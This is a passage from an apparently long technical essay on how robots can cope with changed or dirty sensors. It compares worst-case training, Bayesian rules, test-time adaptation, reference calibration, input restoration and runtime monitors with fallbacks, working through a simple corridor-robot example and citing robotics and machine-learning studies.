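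The method did little when applied to large networks without further changes. These networks can fit every training example, including the rare ones, so the training loss is close to zero even in the worst group, and training has little left to improve. The failures appear only on new examples. In one test, networks had to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures showed waterbirds on land. An ordinary network was right on 97% of new pictures on average but on only 60% in its worst group. When Sagawa and colleagues combined worst-case training with stopping early, before the network had fitted everything, accuracy in the worst group rose to 86% and the average fell to 93%. Their groups differed in things like the background of a photograph, so the result carries over to sensors only by analogy. The method also needs labelled examples from every group, so a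 robot's designer would have to record or simulate readings from dirty and tilted sensors.

Guo and colleagues simulate the disturbances and use the training program to find the harmful ones. At each step, the program scores every kind of disturbance by how much it has recently increased the model's loss, adds a bonus for kinds it has seldom tried, and trains the model on the kind with the highest score. Without the bonus, the program could stop trying a disturbance after one trial in which it happened to do little harm. In undisturbed simulations, the resulting model did almost as well as the original, completing 95.5% of tasks compared with 96.0%.

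### Surviving the loss of some inputs

An older method, from Globerson and Roweis's *Nightmare at Test Time* (2006), deals with sensors that stop contributing. They consider a face-recognition camera whose pixels stop working one after another. A classifier that puts most of its weight on one pixel will fail when that pixel stops working. They describe training as a game in which the designer chooses the weights and an adversary then sets up to $K$ inputs of each example to zero, choosing those whose removal most harms the classifier's performance.

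Their classifier multiplies each input $x_j$ by a weight $w_j$ and adds up the results. With the class $y$ written as +1 or −1, the term $y\,w_j x_j$ is the amount that input $j$ contributes towards the right answer. The adversary deletes the $K$ largest contributions. If their sum is $s$, the worst-case loss on the example is

$$\max\bigl(0,\ 1 - y\,w\cdot x + s\bigr)$$

so the classifier has to be right by a margin of at least 1 even after the deletion. Suppose three sensors contribute 3, 0.2 and 0.2. Together they give a comfortable margin of 3.4, but if the first one dies the margin is 0.4 and the loss is 0.6. Three sensors that contribute 1 each have a smaller margin to begin with, but still have 2 left after any one of them dies, and their loss is zero. Training against the adversary favours the even spread.

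Globerson and Roweis tested a standard classifier and a minimax classifier on artificial data with 20 inputs, deleting the most informative input with increasing probability. The standard classifier's errors rose with that probability, while the minimax classifier's stayed roughly constant. The minimax classifier also lost less accuracy when they removed up to 150 of the 784 pixels from handwritten digits. But on emails described by 185 words, both classifiers did no better than giving every email the more common label once more than 20 of the words had been deleted. Globerson and Roweis also chose $K$ using labelled examples that had lost as many pixels as the test images, and a robot's designer seldom knows so exactly how much of the input will be lost.

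The adversary in this game is also stronger than a real fault. It can delete different pixels from every image, whereas a dead pixel is dead in all of them. Globerson and Roweis describe a version in which the deletions are the same for every example, but it is hard to compute because there are more than $10^{22}$ ways to delete ten of 784 pixels, so they used the more pessimistic version. Neither version covers the corridor robot's dirt, which shifts a reading without deleting it.

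### Expressing doubt where training data are missing

Liu and Ziebart (2014), in *Robust Classification Under Sample Selection Bias*, give the adversary control of the classes instead of the inputs. The designer measures some statistics of the training data, such as the average reading in each class. The adversary can then choose any relation between readings and classes that reproduces those statistics, and the classifier has to choose probabilities that lose as little as possible against the worst choice. The solution has the form

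$$P(y \mid x) \propto \exp\left(\frac{p_{\text{train}}(x)}{p_{\text{use}}(x)}\ \theta \cdot f(x,y)\right)$$

where $f$ contains the chosen statistics, $\theta$ their fitted weights, and the fraction compares how common a reading was in training with how common it is in use. The fraction scales the gap between the class scores. With two classes and a gap of 5, a reading that is equally common in both gets 99.3% confidence. If it is five times as common in use as it was in training, the gap shrinks to 1 and the confidence to 73%. If it never occurred in training, both classes get 50%. This is the reverse of the behaviour that Hein and colleagues proved for ReLU networks, whose confidence grows with distance from the training data.

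On four public datasets with deliberately biased training samples, this classifier always did better than assigning each class a 50% probability. Ordinary logistic regression and the standard method of reweighting the training examples both did worse than that on three of the datasets. Liu and Ziebart say their approach is "not a panacea", and on the fourth dataset both standard methods did better than it because their guesses about unfamiliar examples happened to be good.

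The method has a more serious weakness when a sensor changes. It is robust to gaps in the training data, but not to training data that are out of date, because it assumes a covariate shift, in which readings keep their meaning. It also needs to know how common each reading is in use. For the corridor robot, a reading of 0 is about 3.7 times as common with the clean sensor as with the dirty one. The formula therefore treats 0 as well covered by the training data and gives no reason to doubt the classifier at the reading where it is most wrong.

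### Random changes instead of the worst change

Randomly altering the training pictures takes less computing than any other way of preparing a network for sensor changes. A program changes each picture's brightness or sharpness, for example, or masks part of it, and leaves the correct answer as it was. In *Lights, Camera, Malfunction*, Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka (2026) write their goal as a minimax problem over changes of lighting. Because finding the worst change for every picture would take too much computing, they draw changes at random from wide ranges and rely on those ranges to include the bad cases.

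Training on a mixture of clean and dirty readings minimizes the average loss instead of the worst-case loss, and that average depends on the mixture. Suppose the designer of the corridor robot trains a classifier on data in which half the readings are lowered by 2, as they are when the sensor is dirty. The best threshold for that mixture is −0.97, with an expected loss of 0.42 when the sensor is clean and 0.15 when it is dirty. If only 5% of the training readings are lowered, the best threshold is 0.14, and the expected loss is 0.22 when the sensor is clean and 1.59 when it is dirty. The share of dirty examples in the training data therefore serves as a forecast of how often the sensor will be dirty, even if the designer chose it for convenience.

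Training for the average case works better when the faults have been predicted correctly. *Marginalizing Corrupted Features* (2014) compares Globerson and Roweis's worst-case classifier with one trained to have the lowest average loss under random deletions. The average-case classifier made fewer errors on handwritten digits with randomly deleted pixels, and the paper recommends planning for the average case. *Dropout Training for SVMs with Data Augmentation* (2015) reports the same advantage for a similar method, especially when more than half the pixels are missing. But both tests deleted pixels at random, as the average-case classifiers had been trained to expect. A thumbprint on a lens covers neighbouring pixels, perhaps in the middle of the picture, and stays there until someone cleans it. Globerson and Roweis planned for the worst case because such faults might not resemble random deletion,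 and these experiments do not test that possibility.

### What the designer has to assume

Each of these methods avoids an assumption that ordinary training makes. Amodei and colleagues call a model well specified if the true relation between readings and the world is among those the designer allowed for, so that enough data will reveal that relation. They doubt that designers can often count on this, since nature is usually more complicated than the model. A partially specified model makes assumptions about some aspects of the data and none about the rest. Their example is a straight-line relation $y = \langle w^*, x\rangle + v$, in which the error $v$ averages zero at every $x$ but may otherwise have any distribution. These assumptions are enough to find $w^*$, and the resulting line has the smallest squared error even if some inputs later become more or less common.

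The corridor robot's minimax rule also rests on a partial specification. It assumes bell curves and an offset of either 0 or −2, but not how often each offset occurs. A designer could drop the bell curves too and assume only the mean and standard deviation of the readings. Cantelli's inequality then limits the share of readings that lie $k$ or more standard deviations below the mean to $1/(1+k^2)$. The original threshold of 0.85 is 3.15 standard deviations below the mean for an obstacle, so the robot might miss up to 9% of obstacles, instead of 0.08% with bell curves, and the loss could reach 4.6 or more. Reducing the possible loss from collisions to 0.5 requires lowering the threshold to about −6, at which the robot might stop in front of every clear corridor. Even with a clean sensor, the rule with the best guarantee is to stop every time. Amodei and colleagues raise this worry, that partially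 specified models may be fit only for simple situations or conservative predictions.

They also suggest thinking about the compromise as "machine learning with contracts". In software design, a contract states what a component will do and under what conditions. Most machine learning systems have only an implicit contract, that they work if the data in use have the same distribution as the training data. This condition is rarely true and hard to check, so a weaker one would make a more useful contract. For the corridor robot with a threshold of −0.5, the contract could be that if dirt lowers the readings by no more than 2, the average loss will be at most 0.35 when half the corridors are clear, and at most 0.69 whatever share is clear. An engineer can check that on a test track. Another kind of contract they mention lets the robot optimise its performance freely as long as a known cautious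 behaviour could still bring it to safety.

*If I were a well-intentioned AI*, a series on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers, applies similar reasoning to the goals of a well-meaning but ignorant system. In one example, an agent learns to go through a maze to a red door and is then put in a maze with a blue door and a red window. Its training fits both "go to the door" and "go to the red thing". The series proposes that the agent should notice that the situation is new and keep its behaviour compatible with every goal that fits its training, here by visiting both the door and the window, or by asking which one its designers meant. Visiting both works because the agent can go to one after the other. The corridor robot cannot both drive on and stop, so it would need a third action that is tolerable either way, such as creeping forward slowly enough to make a collision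 harmless.

### How many conditions to prepare for

The most serious practical objection to consistent rules is that someone has to decide which conditions they should cover. Sinha and colleagues note that it is often unclear how large the uncertainty set should be, and they leave the question to roboticists. If the set is too small, the robot may face conditions the rule doesn't cover. If dirt lowers the corridor robot's readings by 3 instead of 2, the robot hits 7% of obstacles with the threshold of −0.5, and its loss rises from 0.35 to 3.3.

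Enlarging the set also has a drawback. The table shows the minimax rule for a sensor that may be clean or have any offset down to the value in the first column.

| Largest drop in readings | Minimax threshold | Highest expected loss | Needless stops on a clear way, clean sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.14 | 20% |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 40% |
| 2 | −0.5 | 0.35 | 69% |
| 3 | −1.4 | 0.46 | 92% |
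| 4 | −2.35 | 0.495 | 99% |

When a drop of 4 is possible, the robot stops in front of 99 out of 100 clear corridors when its sensor is clean, and its guarantee is hardly better than that of a robot with no sensor. This happens because an obstacle seen through that much dirt gives the same readings as a clear corridor seen through a clean sensor. If two conditions in the set make opposite situations look alike, no rule based on that reading alone can do well in both.

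Sagawa and colleagues warn that a broad uncertainty set can produce "overly pessimistic models" designed for implausible cases, so they restrict theirs to groups found in the training data. *Learning Polyhedral Conformal Sets for Robust Optimization* (2026) gives the example of a power company that builds plants nobody needs, and proposes learning the set's shape from data to fit the uncertainty that matters for the decision. *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) recommends plotting average performance against sensitivity for sets of different sizes and choosing from the curve. It also shows that a decision that is robust for one set can be less robust than the ordinary decision for another. For example, if something raises the corridor robot's readings by 2, the cautious rule loses 0.50 per decision, while the original rule loses only 0.44.

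Watanabe and colleagues tested the effect of too large a set on a real robot. To protect a vision-language-action model called SmolVLA from coloured spotlights, they first trained it on pictures with random changes of brightness, saturation, contrast, sharpness and hue, including hue shifts of up to 180°. In simulation, on one group of tasks, the worst spotlight they could find cut an unprotected model's success rate from 89% to zero, while the protected model still succeeded 93% of the time. But the protected model did just as well when they removed all colour from its pictures. It had learned to ignore colour, which the simulated tasks rarely required.

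Watanabe and colleagues then had a real robot arm pick up either a red or a blue ball of the same shape. Under ordinary light, the protected model succeeded in 49% of 80 trials, about as often as if it had picked at random, while the unprotected one succeeded in 79%. Shifting the hue far enough makes a red ball look blue, so the set contained the same kind of contradiction as the corridor with a drop of 4. When they left hue out of the random changes and kept the rest, the success rate was 95% under ordinary light and 89% under the spotlight. Narrowing the other ranges as well did not improve robustness further. With a second model, π0.5, the same change made little difference under ordinary light (51%, compared with 48% without protection), apparently because that model was already poor at telling the colours apart.

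## The case for modelling the change and adapting to it

A robot that follows a cautious rule accepts extra loss on every decision, and it makes most of those decisions with a clean sensor. The corridor robot's worst-case rule loses 0.35 per decision whether the sensor is clean or dirty. Yet the dirt destroys no information, because it moves both bell curves down by 2 and leaves them as far apart as before. A robot that knew this could add 2 to every reading from the dirty sensor, keep its original threshold and lose 0.14 per decision, the same as with a clean sensor. Over 10,000 decisions, it would lose roughly 2,000 less than under the worst-case rule, which equals the loss from 20 collisions.

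To get that saving, the robot has to estimate how its sensor has changed, usually without anyone telling it what was in front of it.

### Giving dirt a probability

A Bayesian designer puts the possible sensor changes into the presumed data model, with a probability for each. If dirt has probability $q$, readings from blocked corridors come from a bell curve around 4 with probability $1-q$ and from one around 2 with probability $q$. For clear corridors the two curves lie around 0 and −2. With $\varphi$ for the standard bell curve, the robot should stop when

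$$100\,\bigl[(1-q)\,\varphi(x-4) + q\,\varphi(x-2)\bigr] > (1-q)\,\varphi(x) + q\,\varphi(x+2)$$

With $q = 0$ this gives the original threshold of 0.85. With $q = 5\%$ it gives about 0.14.

| Rule | Loss, clean sensor | Loss, dirty sensor | Average if dirt has a 5% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore dirt (stop above 0.85) | 0.14 | 6.25 | 0.45 |
| Worst-case rule (stop above −0.5) | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
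| Bayesian rule (stop above 0.14) | 0.22 | 1.6 | 0.29 |
| Sensor condition known | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

The Bayesian rule has the lowest average loss of the three rules that work without knowing the sensor condition, but its loss when the sensor is dirty is about 1.6, more than four times that of the worst-case rule. The 5% estimate can be quite far off, since a threshold of 0.14 beats both alternatives as long as the sensor is dirty between about 2% and 9% of the time. Leaving a change out of the model is worse than misjudging its probability. If dirt lowers the readings by 3, a change to which this designer gave no probability, the robot loses 9.7 per decision.

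Dirt also stays on the sensor from one corridor to the next, so the robot can update its 5% probability of dirt as it drives. A reading of −2 is 7.4 times as likely from a dirty sensor as from a clean one. One such reading raises the probability to 28%, a second from another corridor raises it to 74%, and a third to over 95%. By then the best threshold is about −1.14, and the loss with a dirty sensor is back to 0.14. A fixed rule can't improve this way. But the calculation assumes that half of all corridors are still blocked, which the robot hasn't checked.

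### Reweighting the old examples

For camera images, most methods start from data instead of bell curves. Importance weighting, the standard correction for covariate shift, multiplies the loss on each training example by

$$w(x) = \frac{p_{\text{use}}(x)}{p_{\text{train}}(x)}$$

A reading that is twice as common in use as in training counts double. If readings still mean the same thing, the weighted average loss on the training data equals, on average, the classifier's loss in use. Training on the weighted examples therefore prepares the classifier for the new conditions without new labels.

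However, a few rare examples can end up with nearly all the weight. Suppose the readings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 in training, and the curve shifts by $\delta$ in use. The average squared weight is then $e^{\delta^2}$, and $n$ weighted examples are worth only about $n/e^{\delta^2}$ ordinary ones. A thousand examples are worth 368 after a shift of 1, 18 after a shift of 2, and less than one after a shift of 3. If the readings instead become noisier, with at least double the variance, the average squared weight is infinite. Lecture notes from Carnegie Mellon University (which print the ratio upside down) call this "the small denominator problem".

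Importance weighting would not work for the corridor robot even with unlimited data, because it changes how much the old examples count but not what the robot learns from them about a reading of 0.

### Matching the old averages

A sensor change often alters the statistics of a robot's readings, and the robot can correct the readings until their statistics match the old ones. When half the corridors are blocked, the corridor robot's average reading is 2 with a clean sensor and 0 with a dirty one. If the robot keeps a running average and adds to each reading the amount that brings the average back to 2, it recovers its full performance without labels or a model of dirt.

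Many neural networks can adapt through their normalisation layers, which subtract a mean from the signals passing between layers and divide by a standard deviation. Both values are measured during training, and test-time normalisation measures them again on the new data. In *Tent*, Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020) tested this on small photographs with 15 kinds of artificial damage, such as blur and noise. At the highest severity, test-time normalisation cut the error rate from 40.8% to 17.3%.

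But suppose the corridor robot moves to a part of the building where 90% of corridors are blocked, and its sensor hasn't changed. Its average reading rises to 3.6. The robot treats this as a sensor fault and subtracts 1.6 from every reading to restore the old average of 2. Readings from blocked corridors now centre on 2.4 instead of 4, and the share below the threshold of 0.85 rises from 0.08% to about 6%. The expected loss per decision is now about 5.5, compared with 0.09 if the robot had left its readings alone. The robot should have become more cautious by lowering the threshold to 0.30, so its correction went in the wrong direction.

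An offset of 1.6 in the old part of the building would also produce an average of 3.6. The readings would then have equal peaks at 1.6 and 5.6, rather than a small peak at 0 and a large one at 4, but a robot that tracks only the average can't tell the two cases apart.

### Learning from its own predictions

Wang and colleagues went a step further than normalisation. Their method, Tent, adjusts the network so that its predictions on new data become more confident. It measures uncertainty by entropy:

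$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$$

With two classes, the entropy is 0.69 when both have a probability of 50% and 0.04 when one has 99.3%. For each batch of inputs, Tent remeasures the normalisation statistics, makes its predictions, and then takes one small step to reduce their average entropy. It changes only a scale and an offset for each channel in the normalisation layers, which make up less than 1% of the network's parameters. The reasoning is that confident predictions are more often right, so confidence can be used in place of the missing labels. On ImageNet-C, a large collection of damaged photographs, Wang and colleagues reported an error rate of 44.0% for Tent, compared with 49.9% for remeasuring the normalisation statistics alone and 50.2% for a network trained on adversarial noise.

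The corridor robot shows when this works. Suppose it can adapt only by moving its balance point, the reading at which it assigns "clear" and "blocked" equal probability. This point starts at 2. Predictions are least certain near the balance point, so moving it to where there are fewer readings lowers entropy.

If dirt lowers every reading by 1, the two bell curves centre on −1 and 3, with a valley between them at 1. The balance point starts at 2, moves down into the valley and stops at 1, which is correct. If dirt lowers every reading by 3, the curves centre on −3 and 1, and the correct balance point is −1. But the starting point of 2 is now above both peaks, where readings become rarer the higher the point goes, so it moves up without limit until the robot calls every corridor clear. With the usual drop of 2, the balance point starts almost exactly at a peak, and which way it moves is largely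 due to chance.

More computing would not help the robot, because the wrong answer has the lower entropy. Some readings always fall in the valley between the curves, but almost none fall far above them. Entropy minimisation can therefore improve a classifier that is mostly right but add to the errors of one that is mostly wrong. This fits one of Wang and colleagues' own tests, in which a network trained on handwritten digits misread 71.3% of photographed house numbers and Tent raised its error rate to 79.8%.

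Pseudo-labelling has the same weakness. The robot trains on its most probable class as if a person had supplied that label. With a dirty sensor, the corridor robot would label every reading of 0 "clear", and the next round of training would make the mistake harder to undo.

### Filters and resets

As adaptation continues, each wrong prediction makes the parameters slightly worse, which causes more wrong predictions. In *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026) call the end state collapse, in which the network assigns every input to one of a few classes.

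Researchers have tried to prevent this in several ways. EATA trains only on inputs that give low-entropy predictions, because adapting to uncertain ones can make a network worse, according to *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (2024). *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts* (2023) explains that SAR looks for parameters in a flat region, where small changes hardly affect the entropy. CoTTA averages its predictions over altered copies of each picture and randomly restores some parameters to their original values. EATA's filter would not help the corridor robot, because a dirty reading of 0 leads to one of the robot's most confident predictions and would pass the filter.

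A cruder repair, RDumb, restores the whole network at fixed intervals, for example every 1,000 steps. This reliably ends a collapse, but it also deletes whatever useful adaptation the network had made, and Lim and colleagues show its accuracy dropping after each reset. They reset only when the predictions become unusually concentrated. To measure this, they average the network's class scores over a batch, turn the result into probabilities $\hat p_c$, and compute

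$$C_t = \sum_c \hat p_c \log \hat p_c$$

which is higher when fewer classes dominate. When $C_t$ rises above its own running average, the method resets the layers nearest the output, where the damage from wrong labels starts, and it resets more layers the larger the excess. On a difficult stream of gradually changing image damage, concentration tracked the loss of accuracy closely, with a correlation of 0.88 in size. For a robot the signal is more ambiguous, because in the part of the building with 90% blocked corridors, predicting "blocked" nearly every time is correct.

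A reset also cannot improve the robot's performance beyond its starting level. The corridor robot with a dirty sensor would go back to losing 6.25 per decision.

### Known reference inputs

The robot needs information about its sensor that doesn't come from its own predictions. The simplest way to get it is to measure something whose true state the robot already knows. If the corridor robot charges at a dock with a clear view, it can average 25 readings there to estimate the offset to within about 0.2. After it subtracts that estimate, its expected loss is about 0.15, close to the 0.14 of a clean sensor. The readings at the dock don't depend on how many corridors are blocked elsewhere, so moving to a new part of the building can't bias the estimate. If the gain has changed too, the robot needs a second reference, such as a board at a known distance, because one reference is only enough to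 estimate an offset.

Much of the data on this comes from gas sensors, because they drift so badly. According to *Autonomous Hazardous Gas Detection Systems*, the drift can make a recognition model obsolete within months. Wörner, Eimler and Pein-Hackelbusch (2025) ran an electronic nose with 62 sensors for a year and passed clean air over them before each sample (*Long-term drift behavior in metal oxide gas sensor arrays*). The standard deviation of each sensor's clean-air readings was 26% to 41% of their mean over the year, but only 0.4% to 1.2% in the short term. A reference reading taken just before the measurement therefore removes most of the drift, while one from last year is nearly useless for correcting it.

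Subtracting a sensor's starting level doesn't remove all of the drift. *Drift in a Popular Metal Oxide Sensor Dataset Reveals Limitations* (Dennler, Rastogi and colleagues, 2021) examined wind-tunnel recordings in which the gas entered after 20 seconds. A simple classifier identified the right gas out of ten in 94.3% of trials using only the first tenth of a second, before any gas was present. The original experimenters had recorded the gases in separate batches, often weeks apart, so the drifted starting level indicated when each recording was made and therefore which gas was used. When Dennler and colleagues subtracted the starting level, accuracy at the start fell to chance, but by five seconds it was clearly above chance again because the sensors kept drifting within each recording. The paper lists 17 earlier publications whose accuracy figures may be too high for this reason.

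*LDAC-Net* (2026) points out that subtracting an earlier reading suppresses slow drift but also discards the absolute level, which helps to identify the substance. If the corridor robot used the difference between successive readings, it would get a value around zero whether the corridor was clear or had been blocked all along.

### What labels add

In *Drift-Robust Lightweight Deep Learning on Open Gas Sensor Benchmarks*, Kim, Shin and colleagues (2026) compared adaptation with and without labels on a widely used dataset of sensor drift. It contains 13,910 measurements of six gases, taken by 16 sensors over 36 months and divided into ten batches. Their small network correctly classified 92.6% of new measurements from the first batch, and they then tested it on the other nine.

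| What the network received | Average accuracy on later batches |
|---|---|
| First batch only, no adaptation | 38.7% |
| Its own confident predictions as labels | 37.5% |
| True labels for 5% of each new batch | 39.5% |
| True labels for 10% | 42.2% |
| True labels for 20% | 47.9% |
| All earlier batches with labels, no adaptation | 89.0% |
| All earlier batches, plus adaptation with 20% labels | 97.3% |

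Self-training did slightly worse than doing nothing. Labels helped, though the results varied widely between batches and the test was too small for the gain at 20% to reach statistical significance. A labelled history of earlier drift helped far more than any method of adapting from the first batch alone, but it took three years to collect.

Re-centring may partly explain the low figures. Kim and colleagues subtracted each sensor's median within the batch before classification, including for the 38.7% figure. A chart in *Anchor PCA* (2026) shows that the mix of gases changes from batch to batch, so the median moves when the gases change as well as when the sensors drift. Subtracting it therefore treats a change in the gases as drift, the same mistake the corridor robot made in the building with more obstacles.

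Dong, Li and Yajima (2026), in *Sensor Drift Compensation via Olfactory system and Reservoir Computing*, are more optimistic about working without labels, although they note that engineers often calibrate with labelled data because it reliably restores performance. Their network updates itself after every sample, using its highest-scoring class as the label. In simulations of gradual drift, random drift, sensor failure and abrupt change, it was more accurate than versions without these updates. But each stage of the simulation contained one sample of each of five gases, so the class frequencies never changed, and the simulations did not test whether the network could distinguish a change in the sensor from a change in the world. Dong and colleagues also compare their method with others on the 36-month data, but report only the gas on which each method did best.

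A robot making a simple decision may need fewer labels. *Temperature‐Modulated MEMS Gas Sensor Array Enabled by Physics‐Informed Deep Learning* describes an array after 60 days of ageing. Its F1 score, which combines missed and false detections, was still 94.8% for detecting whether a target gas was present, but only 53.6% for identifying which gas it was.

Robots can also get labels from the results of their actions. *Juno* (2026) describes a robot model that adapts in two steps. It first learns from all its attempts, including the failures, how the world responds to its movements. It then updates its choice of movements using only attempts verified as successful, which keeps the robot from imitating its own mistakes. This method suits tasks in which a failure, such as dropping a block, does little harm, but the corridor robot would incur a loss of 100 for each label showing that a corridor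 was blocked.

### Adapting in the middle of a task

A robot whose camera blurs halfway through a task has no labels and no time to visit a dock, but it still has the plan it made before the blur. Vision-language-action models usually plan a sequence of movements, carry out the first part and then plan again. In the tests in *Adapting Vision-Language-Action Models to Unknown Visual Disruptions During Execution* (Lee, Seo and colleagues, 2026), SmolVLA planned 50 movements, carried out 8 and normally discarded the other 42. If the picture blurs between two plans, those 42 movements were planned from a clear view, and they cover the same moments as the start of the new plan.

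The method, SALT, uses the leftover movements as labels. Each time the robot replans, SALT trains the model for five small steps to produce those movements from the blurred picture, then makes a new plan with the updated model. When blur or fog began partway through simulated household tasks, SmolVLA's success rate rose from 43.9% to 53.2% with SALT, and that of a second model, GR00T N1.7, rose from 58.7% to 66.0%.

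To find out where the gain came from, Lee and colleagues kept the procedure but replaced the leftover movements with a new plan the model made from the blurred picture. Success fell to 42.9% and 56.8%, slightly below the rates for models that did not adapt. They also tried ActMAD, which matches the means and variances of the network's internal signals to values stored from clear pictures. It reached 44.5% and 60.4% but was sensitive to its settings. The step size that suited SmolVLA made GR00T fail every task with clear pictures.

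SALT depends on the robot having clear images before the blur begins. When the blur was there from the start of the task, the robot succeeded in 32.9% of attempts with SALT and 32.5% without it. SALT also discards its changes at the end of each task. A robot whose lens gets dirty during a task may therefore finish that task with SALT's help but get almost no help on the next, because even its first plan will be based on images from a dirty lens.

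Lee and colleagues tested SALT on a real robot arm by digitally blurring the camera images, adding artificial fog, switching off the lights or putting a mesh over a camera. Over three tasks, the arm completed 47 of 240 attempts with SALT and 21 without it. That is a real improvement, but the arm still failed to complete about four in five attempts. Each update also increases planning time from 135 to about 560 milliseconds on a powerful processor.

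### Restoring the picture

Engineers can also leave the robot's model alone and repair its input. Guarnizo Orjuela, Scappatura and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Robustness of Vision-Language-Action Models by Restoring Corrupted Visual Inputs*, put a second network between the camera and the model. It receives a damaged picture and outputs an estimate of the undamaged one. For training data, they recorded successful runs in two simulated benchmarks, one run for each of 60 tasks, and damaged every frame artificially, which gave 48,660 pairs of pictures. The training loss combines three terms:

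$$L = 10\,L_{\text{pixel}} + L_{\text{structure}} + 0.05\,L_{\text{adversarial}}$$

The first term penalises differences in individual pixels, and the second penalises differences in brightness, contrast and structure. The third comes from another network that learns to distinguish restored pictures from real ones, which discourages blurry results. Restoring a picture takes 10 to 50 milliseconds.

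The table gives success rates on the ten household tasks of LIBERO-10.

| Damage to the picture | π0.5 | π0.5 with restoration | SmolVLA | SmolVLA with restoration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 89% | 43% | 33% |
| Black lines over half the picture | 2% | 87% | 0% | 3% |
| Black lines over a fifth | 62% | 89% | 1% | 15% |
| Black square in the centre | 65% | 89% | 16% | 11% |
| Water drops | 68% | 87% | 11% | 15% |
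| Random noise | 87% | 79% | 13% | 4% |

Restoration let π0.5 recover almost completely from black lines, which no cautious rule could have done, because caution does not make the picture clearer. With random noise, restoration made both models worse, although Guarnizo Orjuela and colleagues list the fall from 87% to 79% as a recovery. SmolVLA also lost 10 percentage points on undamaged pictures. Guarnizo Orjuela and colleagues suggest smaller models cope less well with the slight changes restoration introduces.

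The restoring network was trained on the same five kinds of damage used in the tests, so these results are weak evidence of how it would handle other kinds. π0.5 also recovered almost fully from the black square, even though the square hides whatever is behind it. The network had been trained on the same ten tasks and probably filled the gap with what usually stands there. In a corridor that is usually clear, it might replace an obstacle with empty floor, and the robot's classifier would then receive a sharp, ordinary picture and label it "clear" with high confidence. Guarnizo Orjuela and colleagues propose switching restoration on only when the robot detects damage, which would protect performance on clean pictures but would not prevent this error.

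## The case for detecting the change and switching to a fallback

A robot only has to detect that something is wrong before switching to a fallback, whereas correcting its readings would require working out how the sensor has changed. If the corridor robot stops and waits for someone to wipe its sensor, it makes no difference whether the dirt lowered the readings by 2 or by 3, or changed the gain as well.

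With a fallback, the robot also needs no extra caution while the sensor works. Suppose a perfect runtime monitor signals as soon as dirt settles on the sensor, and the robot stops at every decision from then on. It loses 0.14 per decision before the signal and 0.5 after it. If the sensor is dirty 5% of the time, its average loss is 0.16, compared with 0.35 for the worst-case rule and 0.29 for the Bayesian rule.

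A real monitor takes time to react, and during that delay the robot applies its original rule to dirty readings. If the fallback is the worst-case rule, the loss from each decision made during the delay is about 5.9 higher than under permanent caution, while the loss from each decision with a clean sensor is about 0.2 lower. It therefore takes roughly 29 clean decisions to offset one made during the delay. A monitor that needs ten decisions to react is still better than permanent caution if the sensor usually stays clean for more than about 290 decisions.

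### Judging the whole robot

Sinha and colleagues want engineers to judge both perception errors and monitors by their effect on the whole robot. A delivery drone that overlooks a distant bird of an unfamiliar breed will probably fly on safely, but one that overlooks a nearby tree may hit it. A fast drone can miss an obstacle in a single picture and have no time left to avoid it. A monitor that measures only the classifier's uncertainty cannot distinguish these cases.

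A monitor can correctly detect a sensor change and still make the corridor robot worse off if it switches to the worst-case rule after any offset. If dirt raises the robot's readings by 2 instead of lowering them, the worst-case rule loses slightly more than the original rule.

Sinha and colleagues add that a robot has to do something even when its monitor flags its perception as unreliable. They therefore want engineers to design the monitor, the decision rule and the fallback together. A drone whose fallback is to land, for example, might land on a busy road if its sensing is poor.

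Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal (2024) built a monitor on this principle in *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*. Their example is a simulated Cessna that taxis along a runway at 5 metres per second. A neural network uses images from a wing camera to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its angle to that line, and a simple formula turns the two estimates into a steering command. Leaving the runway counts as failure.

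Chakraborty and colleagues calculate the backward reachable tube, the set of starting positions from which the aircraft's own steering will eventually take it off the runway. They do this for morning, evening and night, under both clear and overcast skies. They then collect the pictures the camera would take from those positions and train a second network to recognise them. When that network detects one, a fallback controller takes over. If a picture makes the first network misjudge the position but the aircraft would recover anyway, it does not count as a failure.

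This monitor identified failures better than monitors based on prediction error or uncertainty. *Detecting and Mitigating System-Level Anomalies of Vision-Based Controllers* (2023) had used a similar method but ran its calculation on a grid, which becomes impractical as the number of variables grows. Both versions depend on a simulator that can produce the dangerous pictures in advance. The six conditions in the newer study do not include a dirty lens, so it did not test whether the monitor would recognise one.

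### From the first signal to the return

A monitor calculates a signal from the robot's data, such as the disagreement between several networks or the offset the corridor robot measures at its dock, and compares that signal with a threshold. A common threshold is the value that 95% of normal observations stay below, so about 5% of normal observations will raise an alarm.

When the signal crosses the threshold, the robot has to switch to its fallback, even if the monitoring software has crashed. *Physical AI: Concepts, Techniques, and Challenges* (2026) describes a design in which permission to carry out a plan expires unless the monitor keeps renewing it. If the monitor hangs, the renewals stop and the robot starts its fallback.

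The fallback can have several stages. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) proposes that a robot with no acceptable move should first try to brake. If that fails, it backs up to the last position from which it had an acceptable move, then searches for a new plan among more candidates, and finally calls a person. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) lists fallbacks that let the robot continue part of its work: slowing down, working in a smaller area, and switching off only the skills that need the faulty sensor. It recommends returning to normal operation only after the robot or a person has fixed the problem, for example by recalibrating or replacing the sensor.

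If a robot uses the same threshold for switching to the fallback and for switching back, it can flip between the two when the signal is close to that threshold. Suppose a monitor calculates a trust score between 0 and 1 fifty times a second, and the robot uses its camera whenever the score is at least 0.5. If a half-dirty lens gives scores that average 0.5, with independent random errors, the robot changes mode about 25 times a second.

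Engineers prevent this with hysteresis, using one threshold to leave a mode and a different one to return to it. Suppose the robot stops using the camera when the score drops below 0.5 and starts again only at 0.8. If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.1, a score of 0.8 is three standard deviations above the average and comes up about once every 15 seconds. The gap between the thresholds also makes the robot quicker to stop using the camera than to start again. Engineers can also make the robot wait before it switches. The four-legged robot in *ELEVATE* (2026) changes controllers only after the conditions for the change have held for 0.3 to 1 second.

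### A robot that can walk without its camera

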